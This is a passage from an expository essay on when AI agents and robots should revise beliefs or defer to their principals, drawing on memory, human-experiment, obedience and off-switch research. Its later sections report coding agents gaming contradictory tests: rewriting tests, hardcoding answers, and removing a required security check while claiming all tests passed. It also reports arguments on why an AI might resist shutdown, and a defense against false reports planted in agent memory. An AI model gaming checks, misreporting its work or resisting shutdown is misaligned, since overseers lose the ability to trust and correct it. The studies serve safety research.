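If squares were 10 steps away on average and the agent expected two new holes, it would keep heading for its current hole only if that hole was less than five steps away. When planning took no time, this agent beat the other two at every rate of change tested. As planning took longer, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. However, its designers had told it how often holes appeared, and that rate never changed.

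### When thinking is worth its cost

Schut and Wooldridge took their approach from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as one more action the agent could take. Its value is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus what the agent loses by spending time on it. Suppose the plant robot needs 10 minutes to work out a new watering schedule, and there is a 20 percent chance that this would save it 30 minutes. The expected saving is 6 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes spent deliberating, so the robot should keep its current schedule.

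The same reasoning shows how often to check an assumption. Suppose a check of the valve costs c, the valve jams with a small probability f at each watering, and each watering with a jammed valve costs h. If the robot checks every T waterings, a jam lasts about T/2 waterings before the robot finds it. The cost per watering is then roughly

c/T + f × h × T/2

If a watering robot checks its valve every T waterings, its average cost per watering is lowest when T = √(2c / (f × h)), where c is the cost of a check, f is the cost of a failed watering, and h is the chance that the valve jams on any given watering. If a check costs as much as five failed waterings and the valve jams once in 1,000 waterings, the robot should check every 100 waterings. If the valve jams four times as often, it should check every 50.

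In this formula, an agent should check less often when checks use more resources. Schut and Wooldridge's agent did the reverse and reconsidered sooner when planning took longer. They explain that more of the world changes while a slow planner is planning, an effect the formula leaves out.

Deciding whether to deliberate also takes thought, and it has to take much less effort than the deliberation it might save. Cariani points out that if it took as much, the agent might as well deliberate every time. He objects to fixed intervals because the decision to reconsider should depend on what has changed, not on how much time has passed. He also doubts Schut and Wooldridge's rule, which ignores how many points each hole is worth. He proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough on some single dimension, provided the agent can assess that dimension with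 almost no effort. The robot might interrupt its round for any plant that has visibly wilted, without first comparing whole schedules. Such a trigger is easy to run, but it can miss an option that is fairly good in several respects and outstanding in none.

### Weighting observations by their source

How much an agent should revise a belief also depends on the observation's source. A careful gardener's report should change the robot's belief more than a cheap sensor's reading. Singh (2026) tested this idea on memory systems for language-model agents in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* His system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer. Each new statement comes with a reliability r, the probability that it would report a value if that value were true. If there are only two candidate values, the statement multiplies the odds of the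 one it reports by r/(1 − r).

Singh first tested Nous on a standard set of questions about long conversations. In a comparison on 385 of these questions, replacing the Bayesian update with a rule that keeps the latest value made almost no difference. The conversations contained few contradictions, and Nous had given every statement the same reliability. He then had a language model estimate reliability from the wording, so that "confirmed" raised it and "I think" lowered it. He also wrote 60 scenarios in which statements about a fact conflict or go out of date. The table shows how often each method gave the current value.

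| Kind of scenario | Weighted by reliability | Latest value | Most frequent value | Language model reading every statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact stays the same, with false reports | 100% | 42% | 100% | 75% |
| Reliable and unreliable reports conflict | 100% | 25% | 0% | 83% |
| Fact changes clearly | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Fact changed recently | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| False reports sound confident, true ones hesitant | 0% | 42% | 50% | 17% |

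Weighting helped most against false reports. It did no better than using the latest value when a fact had simply changed, and it failed completely when confidence was misleading. Because Singh had written the other four kinds of scenario so that confident statements were usually true, the results show that the mechanism works when its reliability estimates are good, but not how often wording is a good guide to reliability in real conversations.

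Confident wording is also easy to fake. When Singh wrote falsehoods in an authoritative style, the system gave them an average reliability of 0.96. He therefore capped each statement's reliability according to its source, so wording could lower the reliability but not raise it above the cap. Even 50 false reports from a source capped at 0.2 did not change the system's belief when it also had four trusted reports of the true value. This is because, with two candidate values, the formula divides the odds of the false value by four for each such report. An agent using this formula treats a report from any source with a reliability below 0.5 as evidence against what it says, which is more appropriate for a source that usually lies than for one that guesses.

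The defense failed once the cap rose above about 0.55. The update counts repeated reports as independent evidence, so many slightly credible reports can outweigh a few good ones. The defense also failed when false statements reached the agent through a tool it trusted, unless the system could trace them to their origin. Singh simulated this tracing but did not build it. The cap also blocks true corrections. When he sent accurate corrections through a source capped at 0.3, accuracy on the scenarios with conflicting reports fell from 100 to 54 percent.

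## How people react to surprising evidence in experiments

An agent that weighs reports by their source may also have to revise its opinion of a source, for instance when a report conflicts with its own observations. Economists and psychologists have tested how people do this, and how they react to sudden changes and to possibilities they had not thought of. In experiments with urns, the experimenters know what the urns contain, so they can calculate which conclusion the evidence justified and what people lose by reaching a different one. The results also show which rules people can follow with limited time and memory. They cannot settle how an agent ought to revise its beliefs, since people may reason badly.

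### When advice conflicts with one's own evidence

In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018) had people predict whether a good was worth 0 or 100 units, with both values equally likely. The first person received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time, then stated a percentage probability that the good was worth 100. A second person saw this prediction and stated her own probability. She then received a separate signal, also right 70 percent of the time, and stated a new probability.

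Suppose the first person says 70, and the second, who does not fully trust him, says 65. Under Bayes' rule, she should raise her 65 to 81 if her own signal is good and lower it to 44 if it is bad. People whose signal confirmed their first belief gave the signal about the weight that Bayes' rule requires, but those whose signal contradicted it gave the signal considerably more weight, as if they had received more than one.

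Her distrust of the first person does not justify this, because her 65 already allows for it. That is the right figure for someone who thinks there is an 87.5 percent chance that he read his signal correctly and a 12.5 percent chance that he got it backwards. The contradicting signal is a reason to trust him less, but it lowers the 87.5 percent only to 83.5, and Bayes' rule takes this into account when it gives 44.

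In a control experiment, the same person received both signals, and the asymmetry disappeared. People can therefore handle contradicting signals reasonably well when they don't have to judge someone else's competence.

De Filippis and colleagues suggest that the second person has several theories about the first. She adopts the theory that makes what she has seen most probable and applies Bayes' rule to that theory alone. Suppose she has two theories. In one, he has an 87.5 percent chance of reading his signal correctly, and in the other, he guesses. His prediction alone is equally probable under both, and she starts with the first theory. The table shows the probability of his prediction and her signal together under each theory.

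| Her signal | He usually reads signals correctly | He guesses | Her new probability | Bayes' rule, starting from 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | 0.28 | 0.25 | 81 | 81 |
| Contradicts | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30 | 44 |

A contradicting signal makes her switch to the theory that he is guessing. She then ignores his prediction and uses only her own signal, which gives 30.

This rule, *likelihood ratio test updating*, resembles Ortoleva's, but Ortoleva's agent reconsiders its prior only after an event it thought improbable. Contradicting signals are not rare, since two signals that are each right 70 percent of the time disagree 42 percent of the time. In the published version of the study, de Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022) report that the results also count against *full Bayesian updating*, in which a person applies Bayes' rule to every theory and keeps them all.

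In a further experiment, the second person estimated how likely it was that the first had received a good signal. A Bayesian who said 87.5 percent would lower that estimate to 83.5 percent after a contradicting signal. Participants lowered their estimates substantially, as the theory predicts.

Their distrust was mostly mistaken, because the first person rarely moved in the wrong direction after seeing a signal. When the two signals disagreed, the correct answer was therefore close to 50. Under the payment rule, someone who answered 30 would lose about 4 units out of 100 on average, compared with 0.3 for someone who answered 44. If the first person had been guessing, 30 would have been correct. The experiment can't show how often advisers outside the laboratory do no better than guessing.

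The second person's reaction also differs from the cases in Gershman's account of robust belief, where people protect a belief by blaming an auxiliary assumption. The auxiliary assumption she blames is that the first person is competent, and blaming it makes her give up her belief.

### Tracking a probability that jumps

Gallistel and colleagues (2014), in *The Perception of Probability*, studied how people track a probability that changes without warning. Participants watched a long series of draws from a box containing two colors in a hidden proportion, and used a slider to show their current estimate of that proportion. Their estimates stayed the same for a while and then jumped.

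Participants often left the slider alone for a long time and then moved it, sometimes a long way. They quickly noticed large changes to the box. They could also report that the box had changed, and some later took such a report back after seeing more draws.

Gallistel and colleagues concluded that people keep an estimate until it fits the recent draws badly, and only then look for a point where the proportion changed. On this account, people remember the series as a few stretches, each with its own proportion. They have second thoughts about a change when later draws make it more plausible that the stretches before and after it were really one. This is close to the third view, on which an agent keeps its model until the model fails a test.

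Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2023) challenged that conclusion in *Further Perceptions of Probability*. They argued that participants were doing two separate tasks, estimating the proportion and deciding whether it had changed. In their model, a running average updates the estimate after every draw, while another process accumulates evidence of a change until there is enough to report one. The model reproduced all the patterns that Gallistel and colleagues had described and fitted the data better than Gallistel's model.

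The two accounts are hard to tell apart in the data because the slider shows a person's belief only when she moves it. Suppose her estimate of the share of red is 0.50, she updates it as a running average with a learning rate of 0.05, and she moves the slider only when it is off from her estimate by at least 0.10. She then sees five reds in a row.

| Reds seen | Running average | Slider |
|---|---|---|
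| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A participant can revise her belief after every draw but move the slider only once, at the fifth red. Someone who ignored the first four reds and reconsidered at the fifth could produce the same record.

Gallistel and colleagues had argued that a threshold of this kind could not explain the sizes and timing of people's moves. A fixed threshold rules out small moves, for example, but one that varies from draw to draw allows them. People's second thoughts about a change they have reported are also inconclusive. If evidence keeps accumulating after the report, a few draws typical of the old proportion can make someone withdraw it, even if she does not remember the earlier draws.

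Experimenters could ask for a new estimate after every draw, but asking might make people update more often. A designer who wanted a robot to track changes as people do could use either mechanism, and the experiments give little reason to prefer one over the other.

### Possibilities people had not considered

In both of these experiments, people knew all the possible outcomes. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a new outcome appears. It tests reverse Bayesianism, the theory that people give a new outcome some probability but keep the relative probabilities of the old ones the same.

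A 2022 working paper describes two experiments. In the first, 344 participants at two German universities watched 20 draws from an urn that contained 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, then estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then showed participants a second urn containing a new prize and emptied it into the first. The new prize was worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others. Participants then estimated the probability of each of the three prizes.

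The second urn held 15 balls, so the true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 40 and 60 percent to 32 and 48 percent, and their ratio stayed at two to three. Participants also lowered both estimates, by an average of 8 to 14 percentage points, and the average ratio between the estimates hardly changed. In each of the four groups, the data favored no change in the average ratio over some change, by odds between 7 to 1 and 16 to 1.

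Only about a fifth of people followed the rule exactly by keeping the same ratio. The rest made mostly small changes that largely canceled out. In one group, 61 of 100 people moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, although the average change was tiny. The experiment therefore shows that people have no strong general bias away from the rule, but it doesn't show that they apply it.

Before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 participants gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 100 percent, leaving none for any other prize. Yet the experimenters had warned more than half of them that new prizes might be added. People evidently do not follow Cromwell's rule by default, at least when nobody asks them about other possibilities.

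However, people who state a probability of zero may not firmly believe it. The people who had received the warning asked for 22 to 25 percent more to sell their chance at a prize. Some may have expected something better to turn up, though sellers also tend to ask a high price for any gamble that is hard to assess.

The second experiment included a direct question about other possibilities. Each of 174 participants at the University of Warwick drew 30 marbles, one at a time and with replacement, from each of four virtual urns. After every draw, they estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of each color they had seen, and how many were of any other color. When a new color appeared, the ratios between the old ones again did not change significantly. But in about two thirds of the cases where a ratio stayed constant, the person had left the old estimates as they were, which the software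 let them do by pressing a button.

"Any other color" works like a catch-all hypothesis. Estimates for it fell as people drew more marbles, but about a third of participants still expected another color after the last draw. When a fourth color appeared, people's combined estimates for it and any remaining colors were more than twice what they had just given for "any other color".

The working paper treats this as a known bias in which people give a possibility more probability once someone has divided it into named parts. But a new color is also evidence that people gave the catch-all too little probability, so some increase is justified. The paper argues that the effect of this evidence should weaken as people see more draws, but the increase was larger for later colors. That argument is not conclusive, because a single unexpected draw should raise a small estimate by a larger factor than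 a large one.

### When the old evidence may no longer apply

Someone who wasn't paying much attention would also leave the old ratios alone. Becker (2023) raised this problem in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* when registering a follow-up experiment in which an urn's contents could change partway through. The 241 participants each drew 40 marbles from each of three urns. They knew the contents could change after the 30th draw from the first urn, the 20th from the second and the 10th from the third. Half also knew that the new contents would be five colors in equal numbers.

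Under these conditions, an attentive person should not keep the old ratios between her estimates. Suppose she estimates that an urn contains 60 blue marbles and 30 green ones, then becomes sure that it now contains five equally common colors. She should now estimate 20 blue and 20 green, so blue is no longer twice as common as green.

Becker and colleagues found that when such a change was possible, people eventually replaced their model of the old world with a completely different one. They kept the old ratios when the new world still contained parts of the old one, as when the experimenters emptied one urn into another. This makes it less likely that the earlier results were due to inattention. It also fits Steele and Stefánsson's condition on reverse Bayesianism, that the new possibility should not affect the relative probabilities of the old ones.

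The overhaul is weaker evidence that people replace a failed model as they should under the third view. The experimenters had told participants that the urn might change, so a Bayesian whose prior allowed for this, like Adams and MacKay's agent, would also have dropped the old estimates. A harder test would use a change that nobody had mentioned to participants.

### Surprising results in stories about sport

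People who are surprised in everyday life are rarely given a list of the relevant possibilities. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, studied how people reason when almost anything might be relevant. Participants read short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon tournaments, then judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried or how well they had shot, and who would win the next match. Some stories included an upset, such as a loss by someone who usually won.

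In the first of three experiments, 78 participants were told how strength and effort affected the results. In the second, 80 participants were told little of this. In the third, 20 participants judged stories to which other people had added details of their own, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle.

The researchers compared these judgments with those of a system that builds a new probability model for each story. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, picks out what seems relevant and writes a small model, and a separate program then applies Bayes' rule to it. The researchers also had the language model answer the questions itself, either directly or after reasoning step by step. People's judgments were generally closer to the system's than to the language model's, and the difference was largest in the third experiment. In the biathlon stories, the two were about equally close to people's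 judgments.

People changed their beliefs only modestly after an upset. For example, suppose the stronger of two rowers wins 80 percent of their races, and nobody knows at first which rower is stronger. After one rower wins four races in a row, the odds that they are the stronger one are 256 to 1. One loss reduces those odds to 64 to 1, which is still a probability of more than 98 percent. The language model sometimes abandoned or even reversed its view of which athlete was faster after a single loss, despite the other results.

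Wong and colleagues describe this finding as tentative because it comes from looking through examples rather than a systematic count. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and they expected leading reasoning models to do better. Participants also received all the evidence at once, whereas in the experiment with private signals, people stated a belief before the contradicting evidence arrived. That may be one reason people overreacted there and not here. People may also have overreacted modestly here, since close agreement between average judgments could hide it. Unlike an urn, a fictional athlete has no true strength to compare the answers with, so the study can show that people reasoned much like a Bayesian with a sensible model, but not that their conclusions were right.

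## When an agent should reconsider its model of its principal or its task

The plant robot has to infer from its gardener's orders what she wants, much as readers of the sports stories inferred an athlete's strength from a few results. Suppose the water is ruining the wooden floor under the plant bed, so the gardener starts telling the robot each morning not to water. The robot's designers never considered the floor and gave the robot only two hypotheses, that she wants the plants moist and that she wants them dry.

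The robot starts out 99 percent sure that she wants the plants moist, and it assumes that she gives the wrong order one time in ten. An order not to water is then nine times as probable if she wants them dry as if she wants them moist.

| Orders not to water | Credence that she wants moist plants | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | Waters |
| 1 | 0.92 | Waters, treating the order as a slip |
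| 2 | 0.55 | Waters, still treating the orders as slips |
| 3 | 0.12 | Stops, believing that she wants dry plants |

The robot first assumes her orders are mistakes and then wrongly infers that she wants the soil dry. By the third morning it does what she says, but it might also run a fan to dry the soil faster. If its designers had moved 5 percent of its credence to a third hypothesis, that she wants moist plants but cares more about the floor, it would have obeyed from the second order on and considered the floor the most likely reason for her orders.

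### Obedience and its price

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied when a robot should follow an order and when it should act on its own view of what the person wants. In their model the person knows her own preferences and the robot does not. Each option has features, such as the amount of water, and her preferences are a set of weights θ on those features. She is *noisily rational*, which means that she orders better options more often but not always:

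P(order a) ∝ exp(value of a / β)

With β near zero she always orders the best option, and with a very large β she orders at random. If the two options differ in value by 1, the error rate of one in ten above corresponds to a β of about 0.46.

The paper defines a robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the expected value of what it does minus the value of what the person ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. The ideal robot updates its credences about θ after every order and picks the option that is best for the average θ. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot's advantage is never negative. It disobeys only when it expects a better result than the order would give, and if its model is right, those expectations are correct on average. It obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As it learns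 the person's preferences, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for them.

The proof assumes that the robot's model is right. In simulations with ten options and ten features, some robots had models with too many features and others had models with too few. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot because they could learn that the extra features had no weight. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had always followed orders.

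A wrong estimate of how often the person errs can matter less. If a robot acts on the single set of weights that best fits the person's orders, it behaves the same whatever value it assumes for β, the parameter that sets how often it expects the person to err. Changing β only rescales all the weights, which doesn't change which action scores highest. The ideal robot's behavior can depend on β, so it may perform worse than this robot when its model is faulty, even though its rule is better in theory.

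The best-fit robot also obeys the first order it receives whenever some set of weights would make that order the best option. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for missing features:

1. Obey the first ten orders, whatever they are.
2. For each one, fit the weights to that order alone and check whether they make it the best option.
3. If this fails too often, keep obeying. Otherwise, start acting on the estimated preferences.

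In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and as well when none were.

The test would help the plant robot in some cases. Suppose it can also give half the usual water, and the gardener orders that because it keeps the floor dry. If the robot's model has only one feature, the amount of water, then a positive weight favors full watering and a negative weight favors none. No value of the weight makes half the best choice, so the robot can't explain any of the ten orders and stays obedient. But if she orders no water, "she wants dry plants" explains every order, and the test doesn't detect a problem.

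Falling back on obedience also assumes that the principal's orders are reasonably safe. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models an assistant that can see dangers the person giving orders cannot, and so sometimes has reason to override her. Overriding her risks what Hornig calls a safety trap, where the assistant keeps avoiding harm but never achieves what she wanted.

### Situational confidence

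In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a person pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot considers only the arm's distance from the table, not its distance from people. Her push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so a robot using a standard learning method concludes that she wants the arm closer to the table.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot infer β along with θ instead of fixing it in advance. Their β is the inverse of Milli's, so a high value means that the person acts almost perfectly:

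P(input | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of the input under θ) / Z

Z is the sum of the same expression over everything she could have done. If some θ explains her behavior well, the robot assigns a high β to it. If the most probable β is low for every θ, her behavior looks random under every θ the robot considers, and the robot has reason to suspect that its hypothesis space leaves something out. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's *situational confidence*.

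The next table applies this to the plant robot. Full watering has a value of 1 if the gardener wants moist plants and −1 if she wants dry ones. Half watering has half that value in each case, and cost is the negative of value.

| β | Probability of ordering half, under either hypothesis | Probability of ordering none, if she wants dry plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
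| 4 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

If β = 0 and β = 4 start out equally probable, five orders for half make β = 0 about 185 times as probable as β = 4, so the robot can tell that it does not understand her. Five orders for none make β = 4 more probable instead, and the robot becomes confident that she wants dry plants.

The same thing happened with a real robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. Its model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right hypothesis with high confidence. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis. From a different starting point, however, some of the paths that avoided the body also avoided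 the laptop, and after those paths the robot was confident that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.

For corrections during a task, the robot needs a quicker method, so it estimates β from how efficient a push was. A sideways push that slightly lowers the cup is a poor way to lower it, so lowering it was probably not the point. The robot then changes its weights only to the extent that it thinks a feature it knows explains the push. In a study with 12 participants, when people were correcting a feature the robot did not know, this method brought it closer to the intended behavior than a fixed β did. When the robot knew the feature, the method made no significant difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This is to be expected, because the method prevents mistaken learning but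 does not teach the robot what the person wanted.

The robot also cannot tell from a low β which part of its model is wrong. The gardener may care about something the robot has never considered, which calls for a new hypothesis about her wishes, or she may just have a habit of picking the middle option, which calls for a new model of how she chooses. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these cases. They add that in a large hypothesis space some hypothesis will nearly always fit a few inputs, so the robot needs many varied inputs before it can detect a problem.

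They suggest that a robot working jointly with someone stop and ask when confidence is low. In other settings, they say it may ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring the correction would be the worst response for the plant robot, because the water would keep ruining the floor. Obeying without drawing conclusions about her wishes, as Milli's robot does, at least leaves the decision with the person who knows about the floor.

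### Finding the missing feature

Later work tries to fill the gap once a robot has detected it. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), in Feature Expansive Reward Learning the person demonstrates the new feature by itself. To teach a robot to avoid a laptop, she guides its arm several times from above the laptop to somewhere well away from it, and a neural network learns a feature whose value falls along those paths. In the 2026 paper's own method, the person instead moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object can explain the change. If the gardener put a tray under the bed and then allowed watering, the robot could infer that the tray made the difference.

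*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and carry it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it, because with a β near zero every weight on that feature fits her behavior equally well. It therefore looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if she were controlling them, tells her which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a simulation and a study with a real arm, the robot recovered people's preferences significantly better with these requests than with random requests or passively collected data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which options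 a person should compare.

Both methods assume that the feature is already on the robot's list of candidates. Merker and colleagues use a language model to predict which features people care about, and a current model might well include a wooden floor, but the robot still depends on a person or another system to suggest the feature.

### Does uncertainty give an agent a lasting reason to defer?

An agent that may have misunderstood its principal should let her stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell argued that uncertainty about her wishes gives the agent a reason to do so. If a robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 units to her and a 40 percent chance of being worth -10, acting immediately has an expected value of 2 units. Letting her decide first raises that to 6, provided she stops the action only when it would harm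 her.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts without letting her intervene | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets her decide, if she never errs | 6 |
| Lets her decide, if she errs one time in ten | 5 |

With equal stakes like these, if the robot's credence that the action is good is p and her error rate is e, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better when 1 − p is greater than e, meaning the robot is more likely to be wrong than she is. A robot that is 99 percent sure would therefore override a gardener who errs one time in ten, even if its confidence came from a bad model. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is fallible, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch. Even with uncertainty, an agent may resist shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber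 and colleagues that private information can lead an agent to do so even when it has the right goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a deeper objection, the *problem of fully updated deference*. The robot could instead keep its switch out of reach, learn her wishes by watching her, and then act. If watching her would reveal all her wishes, this option is worth 6, more than deferring to someone who sometimes errs. Once the robot has learned all it can, it gains nothing by deferring, and because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the 2017 paper itself said an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and only then decide.

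That can do harm because an agent cannot learn something its prior excludes. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines a powerful AI with three hypotheses: people want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people try to shut it down, it asks their favorite color, and when they say red, it goes on to make red paperclips. The plant robot could similarly find out exactly how dry the gardener likes her soil and never learn about the floor.

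Russell replied that an AI should never be certain of something false, which could happen only if someone had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He added that if an AI's final view of what people want was only very slightly wrong, they would probably still be much better off than without its help. Yudkowsky answered that the AI does not have to be certain to stop learning. It stops when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and then does whatever is best on average over the hypotheses it has left. He believes that for any learning rule anyone can now write down, that average would be disastrously far from what people value.

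Someone who sides with Russell can go further and argue that if the prior included the truth and the AI has learned it, the AI is right that shutting it down would be bad, so its refusal is not a failure. On this view, the problem is the prior, not deference. But that concedes much of Yudkowsky's point. People want an off-switch because they doubt that they can write a prior that leads to the right answer even with unlimited data, and an AI's uncertainty within a bad prior does not protect them from its errors. Including the truth in the prior may not be enough either. Someone who wants moist plants and nearly always gives the wrong order behaves just like someone who wants dry plants and nearly always gives the right one, so an agent that considers both possibilities cannot tell them apart from the orders alone.

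Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. Berk's theorem shows that this is possible, since an agent whose hypotheses are all false can become almost certain of the closest one. The theorem does not show how far from the truth that hypothesis would be. An agent that still has a lot to learn from people has a reason to defer to them, so its uncertainty can be useful for a time.

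Other researchers are looking for a reason to defer that does not disappear as the agent learns. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate goals. In a version of the off-switch game, these goals are enough to make the agent accept correction, whether or not it is unsure what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify an agent's existing goal so that the agent accepts updates to it.

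### When to ask

In everyday tasks an agent can often simply ask what its principal meant. Let p be the probability that it has misread her, L the loss if it acts on the wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. If her answer would settle the matter, asking saves pL on average, so the agent should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the gardener doesn't want the bed watered, a mistake would give her 50 minutes of work on the floor, and a question would take two minutes of her time. The robot should ask, because asking would save her an expected five minutes of work, which is more than the two minutes it takes. At 3 percent, the expected saving is only 1.5 minutes, so the robot should go ahead without asking.

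The rule needs some adjustments. If one answer would serve for 30 mornings, the saving when p is 3 percent rises to as much as 45 minutes, so the robot should ask. The probability p should include only misreadings that would change the robot's actions. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, and acting on it loses the same amount of time, the saving falls to (p − e) × L, so asking is pointless when she is as likely to be wrong as the robot. An agent that can easily undo its mistakes has a small L and should ask less often.

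A more serious limit is that p comes from the agent's own model. A robot whose model leaves out the floor may put p close to zero and never ask about it, so it also needs something like Milli's test or a check on β. Language models also need a way to estimate p. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) has a model choose between answering now and seeking more information, takes the probability it assigns to answering, and trains that probability to match how often its answers are right. One minus that probability could serve as p, at least on tasks like those in its training.

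### When the tests contradict the task

Anca Dragan, who worked on the obedience, situational-confidence and off-switch papers, used to worry that a cleaning robot would tidy away a house of cards because it lacked the information that people valued it. By 2024, a language model could infer that people probably valued it. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), she writes that she now worries more that a model will correctly predict what people want and still pursue something else, because training gave it a different target.

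Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested a case of this with coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The main instructions told the agents to follow the description, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

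When one answer in each task had been changed, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, but only 2.9 percent of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained problems. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. In one case GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text, so that it could match two different strings at once.

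Changes to the instructions had large effects. The table gives cheating rates on the tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand the task to a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
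| Option to hand the task to a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The rates under looser instructions are hard to interpret because the loosest version told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so an agent could reasonably guess that the user cared more about the tests. The stricter version ruled out that guess, so the 54 percent that remained is better evidence that agents put passing tests ahead of what the user wants. Some agents may still have misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one solution as keeping the software compatible with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it believed this. The option to hand over the task worked very well for OpenAI's models and much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. It ended the run at once, which made it easier for the agent to report a problem.

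The problem persists in newer models. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports an 81 percent cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench, though such rates depend heavily on the instructions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent facing an altered test removed a security protection that the task required it to keep, then reported that all tests passed.

Their own system looks for the conflict before an agent starts work. One model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification of what the program should do. A second model translates the tests into the same formal language, and a third connects the specification to the translated tests. A proof checker then verifies that no program matching the specification could pass the tests. The table compares this system with a majority vote of five judgments by a model that can examine the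 code and the tests and run commands, but gives a verdict without a proof. Both use GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verdict | SpecGuard | Model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tasks: conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Altered tasks: no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered tasks: inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Unaltered tasks: conflict | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts, but it was much less likely to label a broken task as sound. It formally proved 51.1 percent of the conflicts. These proofs are reliable only if the translations behind them are faithful, and when the researchers checked 60 by hand, they judged 52 faithful. On 22 real conflicts from public software projects, the system found nine, missed one and gave inconclusive results for twelve. A proof also doesn't show whether the description or the test is wrong. SpecGuard treats the description as correct, which only the user can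 confirm.

The rule for asking can help decide whether the agent should also stop for inconclusive cases. If it does, it catches about 92 percent of conflicts instead of 57, but it interrupts the user on about 24 percent of sound tasks instead of 6. If one task in 100 contains a conflict, the extra interruptions are worthwhile only if letting a conflict through is more than about 50 times as bad as an interruption. If one task in ten contains a conflict, the threshold falls to about six times.

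## Whether language models follow evidence that contradicts what they know

An agent that detects a contradiction may still fail to change its mind. To revise a belief properly, a language model has to work out how much the evidence should change its credence, then let the result override something it learned in training. Recent experiments show that current models can work out the change very well but often fail to let it override what they learned.

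### Calculating a posterior

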